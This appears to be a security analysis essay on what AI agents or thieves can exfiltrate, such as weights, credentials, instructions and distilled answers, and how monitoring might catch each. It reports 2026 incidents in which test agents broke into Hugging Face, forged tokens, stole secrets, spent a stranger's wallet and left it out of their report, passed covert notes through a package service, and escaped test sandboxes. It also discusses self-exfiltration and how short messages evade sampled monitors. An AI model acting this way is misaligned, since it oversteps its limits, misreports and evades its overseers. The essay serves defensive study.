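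Members of the US Congress have also asked Anthropic for more information about the incidents. A follow-up letter published by Congressman Greg Casar's office listed questions the company hadn't fully answered, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answer would help show which credentials an agent could find, which can't be worked out from the bandwidth limit and the size of the weights.

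## What was taken in known incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. As a result, OpenAI has had to work out which systems and credentials its agents could reach. Both companies have since published accounts of what the agents took.

### What the agents took from Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without some of its usual safeguards, in an environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI let the agents install software through an internal package service, and they found a way to reach the internet through it. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions and set out to get them. OpenAI (2026) called them "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. A research model that OpenAI never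 meant to release did most of this, and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company later identified five customer datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym, according to the timeline reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives a longer list, with sizes for two of the files.

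| What the agents took | Size | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym file from a user's account | 731 MB | Private test material |
| CyberGym archive | 16 MB | Private test material |
| Four private code repositories | Not given | Hugging Face source code, in one case with its full history |
| Dozens of outside companies' API keys | A few KB, at 100 bytes each | Possible access to those companies' services |
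| Key to the company's private network | Probably under 100 bytes | A connection to internal systems, including source code |
| Signing key | Probably 32 bytes | Access tokens that the agents could make themselves |

The agents used the smallest item they took, the signing key, to forge an access token, and with that token they downloaded the largest, the 731 MB file. The key was probably of the EdDSA type mentioned in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). If it was a 32-byte Ed25519 key, which is one kind of EdDSA key, the file was about 23 million times as large.

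A volume alarm with a margin of 150 GB a day, as in the earlier example, would have missed even the file, which is half a percent of that margin. On the small AI safety team's network, the file would have doubled a normal day's traffic and set off the alarm there.

The agents also used credentials that other people had already exposed. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a message board the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's package service. Any agent that read the board could use them. During the same incident, agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

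Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. Its network logs also rule out bulk extraction from one internal database that the agents read, according to noze. This is good evidence that the agents didn't take the whole database, but they could still have taken a few records or a password. Similarly, the count of five datasets covers customer content, not everything the agents reached, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

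### How Hugging Face and OpenAI noticed

The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about two and a half days later, on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a correlation among several alerts exposed the intrusion. According to noze, several tools had produced warnings during the attack, but the system failed to raise their priority. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

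Working out which credentials to cancel was harder. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. Cancelling only those might have left the rest working. Hugging Face also began replacing secrets more broadly as a precaution, which didn't require a complete list of the stolen ones.

OpenAI had more warning but took longer to understand what was happening. Its agents had been leaving each other notes in the package service since May. In one of the first notes, only a few dozen characters long, an agent asked others to upload a missing file. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

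On 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it stopped working. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. In this case volume did lead to detection, but through an outage on an internal service rather than an alarm on outgoing data. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, before the people in charge of incident response had understood the significance of the notes.

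On 13 July agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key material that the earlier ones had left behind. The stolen key still worked, so they used it to make a new administrator credential without repeating the theft. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also covers this episode.

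The times for 19 July show how little a quick alert can help when the payload is small:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual identity-related requests |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores its credentials |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool and, at 100 bytes each, would take up less than 100 KB. The agents read them, but that doesn't prove the secrets left OpenAI's network. The alert came more than two and a half hours before the agents read them, and responders still didn't stop the tests in time. Taking five hours to respond would matter much less if stealing model weights took several days.

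On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own intrusion, and this overlap connected the two investigations (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was unaware of the break-in for about a week.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings. The public record of the June warnings and the 956 secrets still depends mostly on OpenAI's account.

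### The API key that reached Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had obtained an API key through a flaw in a data collection platform and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two of those weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

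The key the contractors used was probably about 100 bytes long. They never reached the weights or exposed customer data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic contained their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day.

Responding in less than 90 minutes would hardly have shortened the two weeks of access, so Anthropic needed to notice it sooner. Anthropic had issued the key and could have seen it in use, but the requests came through a vendor environment. Contractors normally query models there all day, so a few more requests may not have looked unusual.

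Press reports from the same month may describe the API key case, since the timing and vendor environment match. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a group from an online forum accessed Mythos Preview with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group located the model using details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training company. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that the group had been using the model continuously since its release and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and saw no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. These could be two incidents, because the press described a contractor's own credentials, while the later account describes a key obtained through a flaw.

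### Thefts that OpenAI found months later

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began publishing other cases of its agents misbehaving. By 16 October it had listed 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September.

In one of the four, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead. Such data is fairly compact. Even daily figures for 1,000 hospitals would be fewer than 9 million entries, or about 175 MB at 20 bytes each.

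In another case, an agent that needed funds for a coding task paid with a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, which it had found in public. The private key that controls such a wallet is usually 32 bytes long. Kovacs (2026) notes in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that the wallet held test currency and that the agent left the payment out of its report. The agent made the payment on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

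Kovacs also describes models that OpenAI had asked to look up public data. Instead, they broke into live systems, forged access tokens and took records that weren't public. If a forger has the real signing key, cancelling one forged token doesn't help for long, so the issuer has to replace the key.

Stealing credentials can take far less time than discovering the theft. A campaign in September 2026 collected thousands of them in under six hours. At 100 bytes each, 5,000 credentials would take up half a megabyte.

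### A Microsoft signing key and the Drift access tokens

An earlier theft that did not involve AI models shows how much data a small secret can expose. In 2023, intruders obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. They used it to forge access tokens and read mailboxes belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to a 2024 review by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board. The board judged that the intruders were affiliated with China.

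The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. If the average email was 75 KB, the total was 4.5 GB, more than two million times the size of even a 2 KB key.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023, after the forged tokens had been in use for about a month. Its security staff had written their own rule to flag unusual reading of email. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft then offered only to customers who paid for a premium service, so many of the other victims had no such record. By the time of the review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the intruders had obtained the key, so they could have had it for years.

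The other case involved Drift, a sales chat tool made by Salesloft. Drift held access tokens that let it read its customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Intruders stole these tokens and used them to export customers' data between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Even at 2 KB per organisation, the tokens would have totalled only about 1.4 MB.

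Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the exports began. This cut off the intruders' access to Salesforce, but they still had the exported records, which they searched for passwords and cloud access keys. The internet company Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own API tokens in its stolen customer support records and replaced them all. A company in this position has to search all the stolen data for other credentials, because revoking the original token doesn't disable them.

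### What companies detect and disclose

In most of these cases, someone noticed a thief using a credential but not copying it. Hugging Face had already faced this problem in 2024, when an intruder got into Spaces, its service for sharing AI apps. The company could say only that it suspected the intruder had accessed some of the secrets stored there (Gülen, 2024). It revoked the credentials it thought were affected.

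The theft of a key may go unreported if the thief never uses it or uses it only for normal-looking requests. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent thieves whose activity was easy to notice. They may also overrepresent AI agents under test, since OpenAI keeps its agents' written reasoning and could search millions of old records for misbehaviour, whereas human intruders don't leave their victims such a record.

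Companies then choose how much to disclose. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Its public list had 19 entries three weeks later. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because one entry can involve several organisations and some notifications may concern trivial events, but the gap is too large to treat the list as a complete count of victims.

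Outside researchers have also found cases missing from OpenAI's disclosures. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reported undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki and used it to trade tips on cheating in tests. In its statement about the takeover, OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of the attack, but argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents (Fortune, 2026).

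In 2023 a hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. OpenAI couldn't revoke that information, and the theft didn't become public for more than a year. According to a New York Times report relayed by TheBlaze, OpenAI assumed the hacker was an individual with no ties to a foreign government and didn't inform the FBI at the time.

OpenAI appears often in this record partly because it has published so much. A company that disclosed nothing would appear to have had no incidents, so comparing companies by their number of known cases would favor those that disclose less. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools for investigators to consult. Consistent records would also make payload size easier to measure. Exact sizes are public for only two of the items taken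 from Hugging Face, and most of the other sizes here are estimates.

### LLaMA and the absence of confirmed weight thefts

No one has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights over a network. The best-known leak of weights involved LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta released in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. The leaker presumably had approved access or got a copy from someone who did.

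Meta's four models together had about 117 billion parameters, or 235 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sending that much data over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second takes a little over five hours. An egress limit at Meta would have made no difference, because the company had deliberately sent the files out. In a similar case in January 2024, Mistral AI said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

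Current models are larger, but their size would be little protection in the same situation. Sending 5 TB at 100 megabits per second takes less than five days, and 5 TB fits on a portable drive. The calculations about limited connections apply only while the weights are behind a boundary the developer controls.

The lack of confirmed thefts of weights over a network could mean that the weights' size and the controls around them protect them well, or that few capable thieves have tried. The agents in Hugging Face's systems had administrator-level access at a company that stores a vast number of models, yet Hugging Face found that they had left customers' models alone. The agents were looking for test solutions, so the incident provides little evidence of how hard it would have been to take weights. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview didn't need the weights to use the model.

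Thefts may also have happened without becoming public. If developers notice half of all weight thefts and disclose half of those they notice, each theft has a one in four chance of becoming known, and the chance that three thefts would all remain secret is 42%. If developers notice 80% of thefts and disclose 80% of those, that chance falls to just under 5%. Nobody outside the companies knows which assumption is closer to the truth. LLaMA's leak became obvious because the leaker shared the weights publicly, but a state that wanted a model for its own use would have good reason to keep its copy private.

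## Which goals can be met through permitted traffic

A state that stole a model's weights and kept them private could use them for years without the developer knowing. The contractors who reached Claude Mythos Preview with an API key lost access within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning about it. The key was billions of times smaller than the weights and much easier to take, but it worked only while Anthropic accepted it.

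A small item is easy to exfiltrate, but the success of the theft also depends on whether the item works without its issuer, whether anyone can revoke it, and whether using it leaves a trace.

### Full weights

A thief can run stolen weights without the developer's permission, and the developer can't revoke them. A private copy sends the developer no requests, so its use leaves little trace. The thief needs hardware, though. Holding 5 TB of weights in memory takes 18 AI chips with 288 GB each, which would cost about $53,000 a month to rent at an assumed $4 an hour per chip. A state or a large company could easily afford that.

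The main obstacle to stealing full model weights is getting 5 TB out. The theft may take days under a cap on outgoing data, or years if the thief has to hide the weights inside normal answers. Permitted traffic is therefore a poor route for full weights, although a successful theft would do lasting damage.

### Adapters and small models

Under most transfer limits, a thief can send out a 100 MB adapter within minutes or hours. If the adapter modifies a public model, the thief can run it immediately and nobody can revoke it, but if it modifies a closed model, the thief needs that model too.

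Small models are also hard to protect by relying on their size, even if a thief needs the complete weights. The weights of gpt-oss-20b are 13.7 GB, and a private model that large could be sent out in 20 minutes under a cap of 1 TB a day. Hiding it in text answers to 200,000 accounts, at a total of 600 MB a day, would take 23 days. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, the thief would have about an 80% chance of finishing undetected.

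The damage from stealing a small model depends on what the model can do. Anyone can download capable small models for free, so a stolen one is valuable mainly if its developer has specialised it. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt was unsure how much it matters to secure weaker models, but thought it at least somewhat important.

Greenblatt also considered an intruder who uses the developer's servers to train a small copy of a large model and then steals the copy. He thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because it would occupy many chips for a long time. The intruder would also have to set up the training run. Unless chips were extremely scarce, taking the developer's code and training a model elsewhere might be just as easy.

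### Credentials used from outside

A stolen credential works only if its issuer accepts it, and each use gives the issuer a chance to notice the theft, though noticing can take a long time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cybercriminals who stole AI API keys from software vendors. One of them used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment.

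In another of these intrusions, the attackers used one developer's access token to gain full administrative control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A one-hour token would have expired before they finished, but they might already have created other credentials.

Revoking a credential also can't undo what a thief has already done with it. One affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Even at 10 KB per set, the tokens would total about 21 MB. As with Drift, revoking the first credential would leave the copied tokens working.

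### An agent program with a stolen key

A stolen API key can be used to run something close to a copy of an AI agent. A basic agent program, which sends requests to a model and carries out the actions in its replies, may need only a few kilobytes of code. With its instructions and a key, it could be under 10 KB, or about 500 million times smaller than 5 TB of weights.

Someone could run this package on an ordinary rented computer, and the agent would have the full abilities of the developer's model. But the model would still run on the developer's servers. The agent would send the developer a request at every step, and it would stop working when the developer cancelled the key.

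A supply of keys makes revocation less effective. If each key lasted three weeks, ten keys totalling 1 KB, used one after another, would keep the agent running for 30 weeks. Cancelling one key at a time would only interrupt the agent, so the developer would need to recognise it by its behaviour.

The program could also switch to a public model such as Kimi K3, which no one can shut down remotely. It would no longer depend on the original developer, but it would lose that developer's model. It would need either hardware to run the public model or an account with a company that hosts it.

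### Research ideas and code

A page describing a new training method takes up 2 to 4 KB. Unlike a credential, it has no issuer who can revoke it. If a competitor uses the method, the developer may see only that the competitor's next model is better than expected, which could have many other explanations.

The page's value depends on who has it. Someone with chips, data and experienced researchers might use it within weeks, while most criminals could only try to sell it. A thief may also struggle to tell which of a company's many ideas work, but could take 10,000 pages instead of choosing. At 4 KB a page, that is 40 MB, less than a typical adapter.

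Code is larger than a short description but often easier to use, because it contains working details the description leaves out. Anthropic reports that an intruder it links to Russian espionage stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Over several days, the intruder worked out the product's architecture, hardware parts and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. The victim wasn't an AI company, but the case shows how much a skilled reader can learn from stolen code.

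AI agents could also leak small amounts of sensitive information, such as a page of research notes. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) listed leaks that sabotage the AI developer as a separate danger from self-exfiltration. Anthropic's February 2026 report and its April update still list self-exfiltration, which requires moving far more data, among the main dangers, but they no longer include a separate entry for leaks. Controls designed to protect model weights offer almost no protection for a page of notes, so a developer has to rely on limiting who can read the page and where agents can send text.

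### Self-exfiltration

A model copying itself out would have to move the same 5 TB as any other thief. Anthropic describes the model then setting up software on an outside server and paying for or stealing enough computing power to keep running. At the assumed rent of $4 an hour per chip, renting that power would cost about $53,000 a month. Each payment or stolen server could leave a trace, though the people who saw it might have no connection with the developer.

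Heavy compression would make it easier for a model to smuggle out its own weights, but heavily compressed weights need further training. The model couldn't simply start itself at the other end, and an accomplice or another model would have to repair it.

In April 2026, Anthropic argued that even if Mythos Preview exfiltrated itself and kept running, the model's potential to cause major or irreversible harm would be low compared with most of the other dangers in Anthropic's report. The company expected that running independently without detection would be near or beyond the model's abilities. It also suggested that the safety benefit of catching an attempt might outweigh the damage from a successful one.

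Anthropic rated the limited stakes and Mythos Preview's likely lack of any wish to escape as moderate reasons for reassurance, and monitoring and weight security as weak ones. Its case therefore depended more on what the model would want and could do than on the difficulty of moving terabytes. Anthropic acknowledged that even a failed escape could cause harm, because criminals might steal the weights from a poorly protected outside server.

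The argument about limited abilities is less convincing for later models. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, forged access tokens and spent a stranger's test cryptocurrency. None of them copied their own weights, but they showed some of the skills that an escaped model would need. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of its internal Model 2 because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability.

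According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), the August report treats self-exfiltration as an irreversible threat but still predicts that Anthropic will contain it before it causes catastrophic harm. The essay says the most important claim in the report's argument is that models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. Mowshowitz saw no reason to assume an escape by Model 2 would be anything but "quite bad".

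### Short instructions to an accomplice or another AI

A one-line instruction takes up about 150 bytes. It has no issuer who could revoke it, and deleting it doesn't help once the recipient has read it. But it only works if the recipient understands it, is willing to act on it and has the necessary access.

In April, Anthropic argued that copies of Mythos Preview would find it hard to share a complex plan unnoticed. Within the company, the copies could communicate by editing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post text for them. Employees or automated monitors watch these channels, and recent models often struggle to invent complex ciphers that monitors can't decode. Anthropic concluded that if a large plan of this kind spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, someone would probably come across it.

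Much of this reasoning doesn't apply to a one-line instruction. A line such as "check the shared folder first" needs no cipher, because it could be part of ordinary work, and it may need to reach only one other copy. Suppose each recipient reads the line once and a monitor samples recipients' activity independently, at the rates Anthropic reported in August.

| Recipients | Chance of sampling the line at 0.2% | Chance at 25% |
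|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 58% |
| 300 | 45% | almost 100% |

A monitor that samples the line must still recognise it as suspicious. Wide distribution therefore helps the defender, as Anthropic argued, but a message to a few copies could easily go unnoticed in less closely watched traffic.

The length of a message also depends on how much the recipient already knows. Another copy of the same model has the same training and skills, so the sender only has to send what is new, such as a location or a password. As models improve, they may need less explanation to carry out a difficult task.

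In tests of large groups of agents, Anthropic found that coordination became much harder when agents depended on each other's work. Agents searching separately for software bugs avoided this problem, because if one missed a bug, the others' work wasn't affected. A one-line instruction is therefore most useful for separate tasks, such as searching a particular system.

Incidents support both sides of the argument. OpenAI's agents found an unmonitored channel, the package service they used as a message board, although Anthropic had considered the risk of models finding such channels low for Mythos Preview.

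In the other case, Anthropic had asked a group of agents to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. Claude was willing to improve known methods but refused to invent new ones, and the refusal spread to several agents through a shared notebook. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discovered this only three days later, when someone reviewed the notebook by hand. The text was readable and a person eventually found it, which fits Anthropic's argument, but three days is far too long if the message contains a password or an instruction for another agent to act immediately.

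### Misuse inside the developer's network

Someone who controls a developer's servers may not need to take anything. They could run the model there without the usual safeguards and use it to write malicious software or tamper with research. An egress limit doesn't affect work that stays on the servers, and any results sent out could be small enough to fit within the limit.

Anthropic considered a scenario in which a model starts an unmonitored copy of itself and keeps it running. The copy could have its own chips or be a program with special access to the company's API. Anthropic warned that even one successful launch could have serious consequences. It saw no sign that Mythos Preview had goals that would motivate this, but thought the model might do it to get around a limit while working on a task.

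Unlike stolen weights, an internal copy runs on the developer's hardware, so the developer can shut it down. Many Anthropic employees might also notice and investigate unexplained use of AI chips, because the chips are so valuable, and fewer might notice a large volume of API traffic with special access. The longer the copy runs, the more security checks it has to evade, including new ones.

These traces are useful only if someone records and reviews them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company ran its data-labelling contractors' traffic without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. This affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning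 misuse.

Greenblatt guessed that developers could make it hard for such misuse to continue without eventually being detected. But even brief misuse could do lasting harm, for example if the intruder used the model to attack another organisation.

### Training a rival model on purchased answers

A company can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. A rival doing it without authorisation collects the answers through fake accounts or buys them from resellers. The answers leave through the service's normal customer traffic, so an egress limit can't block them without also blocking the service.

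Anthropic counts an operation as a successful distillation attack if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in high-risk skills such as coding, hacking or biology. At 4 KB each, about the length of a typical answer to a competition mathematics problem, 10,000 transcripts would total 40 MB, which is 125,000 times smaller than 5 TB of weights. If they were long coding sessions of 50,000 text tokens, they would take up about 200 KB each and total 2 GB.

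Real operations can be much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. At 4 KB each, they would total about 600 GB. At its peak, the operation collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 12 GB, which would not trigger a volume alarm with a margin of 150 GB. At that rate, collecting 10,000 exchanges would take about five minutes.

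Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. China has rejected similar allegations by the US government, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

The number of requests per account is more revealing than the total volume. Alibaba's peak traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts averaging roughly 850 exchanges a day each, which is a lot for one person. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Banning one account had little effect because another replaced it.

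Buying existing transcripts leaves even less evidence. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through other apps and services. The original requests came from real users with ordinary questions, and the developer might never see any traffic from the buyer.

Distillation gives the rival an imitation of the model, not its weights. The imitation's quality depends partly on the number of answers collected and the computing power available for training, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In Anthropic's experiments, distillation significantly improved models with fewer exchanges than these operations collected. The improvements can extend to hacking and biology even when the answers contain little about either subject, and the original model's safeguards don't carry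 over.

Anthropic can close accounts but can't recall answers it has already sent, so it tries to make its model's answers less useful for training. It does this by summarising the model's reasoning and rewriting some of the text between its actions. In tests, this clearly reduced the training benefit for coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

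Distillation can also turn temporary access into a permanent gain. Mowshowitz's main worry about the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview was that someone might have used their key for distillation. At 850 exchanges a day, two weeks of access would yield almost 12,000. No public evidence shows that the contractors did this, but cancelling the key wouldn't have recovered any transcripts they had saved.

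### Where calculations, experiments and incidents agree and clash

All three kinds of evidence suggest that small secrets are easy to exfiltrate. Neither egress limits nor output verification would delay the theft of a key for long, and thieves repeatedly took credentials in the known incidents.

The evidence on bulk data conflicts. The calculations make a terabyte look conspicuous, but ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, which is larger than a 5 TB model compressed to 719 GB. The calculations apply only where someone enforces a cap or responds to an alarm, because a file's size doesn't protect it otherwise. The case therefore doesn't show that the calculations are wrong for a developer with working controls.

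Revocation also works less well in practice than in theory. A key that expires after an hour gives a thief little time, but in the known cases stolen keys often worked for weeks. This is partly because many services still issue keys with no expiry date, and partly because issuers don't recognise that the requests come from a thief.

The compression experiments suggest that a well-equipped thief could make weights much smaller and repair them later. The AI companies that Anthropic accuses probably have the chips and skills to do this, yet they collected answers instead, perhaps because that was cheaper and less risky than breaking in. Their choice is weak evidence about how hard it is to steal weights, because a successful theft might remain secret and Anthropic can report only the operations it detected.

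The table compares the goals using the sizes and assumptions above.

| Goal | What has to leave | Works without the issuer or developer? | Revocable? | Trace of use | Feasible through permitted traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal full weights | 5 TB, or about 700 GB compressed | Yes, with enough chips | No | Little if the copy stays private | Hard where the developer enforces limits and inspects answers |
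| Steal an adapter | 10 to 200 MB | Yes, if the base model is public | No | Little | Usually |
| Steal a small model | About 14 GB | Yes | No | Little | Often, though inspection can slow it to weeks |
| Use a credential from outside | About 100 bytes | No | Yes | Issuer's logs | Yes, until the issuer blocks it |
| Run an agent program on a stolen key | Under 10 KB | No | Yes, one key at a time | A request for every step | Yes, while the developer keeps serving it |
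| Take research ideas | 2 to 4 KB a page | Yes | No | Almost none | Yes, but the value depends on the reader |
| Take code | Megabytes to gigabytes | Mostly | No, except for any credentials in it | Little | Usually |
| Send a short instruction | About 150 bytes | Yes, with a willing and able recipient | No, once read | The message and the recipient's actions | Yes |
| Self-exfiltration | 5 TB, or less with later repair | Yes, with chips and money | No | Preparations and payments | Hard, and staying in operation is harder |
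| Misuse inside the network | Nothing | No | Yes, by shutting it down | Chip use and internal logs | Egress limits don't apply |
| Train a rival on answers | 40 MB to 2 GB for 10,000 transcripts | Yes, after collection | Accounts yes, saved answers no | Account activity, or almost none if bought | Yes, but it produces only an imitation |

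## Where monitoring effort should go

An AI developer with the budget for one more security project this year could tighten the egress limit around its weights, monitor the use of its credentials more closely, or restrict permissions so that a stolen credential gives access to less. Any of these could be a sensible choice, depending on how often each kind of theft happens, how much damage it does, and whether anyone can detect it as it happens.

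### Three views of what comes first

The case for putting volume limits first is that the theft of weights can't be undone, so a thief needs to succeed only once. A limit is also simple to enforce, and because it only counts bytes, encoding the data differently doesn't get around it. In building such a limit, Anthropic also learned how data was leaving its systems. But once the limit is about as low as customers' needs allow, further work on it gains little.

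Others would monitor credentials first because thieves steal them more often than weights. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) cites a 2022 Verizon report that ranked credentials among the two types of confidential data breached most often. That ranking is old and covers all industries, but known AI incidents fit it. They include many credential thefts but no confirmed theft of frontier weights over a network.

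Monitoring priorities should depend on how much damage each kind of theft does, as well as how often it happens. Suppose a company has 100 credentials stolen a year and its weights stolen once every 20 years, which is 2,000 credentials for every copy of the weights. Credentials then deserve priority only if losing the weights does less than 2,000 times the damage of losing an average credential, and losing a frontier model's weights could easily do more.

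A better reason to start with credentials is that they are a common route to the weights. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for working keys exposed by accident. One access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, gave administrator control over the code that sets up a company's entire infrastructure. Someone watching for misuse of such a token might stop a theft of weights before the transfer begins.

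The third option is to reduce what any secret can do. No monitor reliably detects 100 bytes leaving, so a company should assume that some of its secrets will get out. The 119 working GitHub tokens that Demir and colleagues found gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. The average was 82 per token, but some gave access to none and one to 3,496. Cutting the permissions of the few most powerful tokens would have removed much of the danger without any need for detection. Owners don't always know which tokens are the most powerful. One firmware developer told the researchers that the exposed credentials could only read public code, then checked and found that they had full access.

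Narrow permissions can block access that engineers and AI agents need for their work, and people who wait too long for it find ways around the rules. The system that issues these narrow credentials also becomes a target. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets from one such service.

These priorities use different resources, so they compete less than they might seem to. A cap is a one-time engineering project, monitoring credentials takes staff time every day, and cutting permissions mostly inconveniences the rest of the company. A frontier developer should probably build the cap first and then only maintain it. Most of the daily attention should go to credentials, and the developer should cut permissions where it can't expect monitoring to detect exfiltration. A company that only rents access to someone else's model has no weights to protect and can skip the cap.

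### The best place to see each payload

| Payload | Where to look | What would stand out | What could be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Network boundary and storage access records | Excess traffic, or an unfamiliar machine reading the file | A slow theft from a server that already holds the weights |
| Adapter or small model | Storage access records | A reader who doesn't normally use it | Copying by someone who does |
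| Credential | The issuer, when someone uses it | A new location or an unusual request | Use that resembles the owner's |
| Research notes and code | Document and repository records | One account opening hundreds of items | A single page |
| Short instruction | Destination and receiving account | An unknown account, even on an approved service | A message to a familiar account |
| Misuse inside the network | Records of chip and API use | A job or key with no owner | Work hidden inside an approved job |

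Payload size matters much less in storage logs than at the network boundary. A 100 MB adapter is too small to stand out in a day's outbound traffic, but reading it from storage creates a log entry, just as reading 5 TB of weights does. Storage logs can't replace monitoring at the network boundary, though, because an inference server reads the weights when it starts and then keeps them in memory, so an intruder on that server may never access the storage system.

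For short instructions, the account can matter more than the destination. Anyone can open an account on a public code-hosting site, so a company that approves the whole site approves every account on it. Approving only the company's own account is much stricter. Checking the destination alone wouldn't have revealed the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another, because the agents used an approved internal service. They were writing messages to a service meant for fetching software, which was unusual.

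Totals are no more useful for detecting misuse inside the network. An unapproved copy of a 5 TB model would need about 18 chips, less than 0.004% of a fleet of 500,000. Comparing running jobs with approved jobs could still expose the copy, and the same comparison works for API keys.

Such records help only if someone reads them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from supposedly isolated hacking tests and got into the systems of three organisations. One model reached a production database, and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incidents. The company eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify four evaluations in which its models had reached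 the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*), and the same outside partner had built all four.

Anthropic couldn't have done the search without the transcripts. But trying to open an outside connection from each test environment before the test began might have found the fault much sooner. Anthropic already runs such checks automatically on some of its infrastructure, for example to confirm that two machines can't exchange traffic when they shouldn't.

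### A thousand false alarms a day

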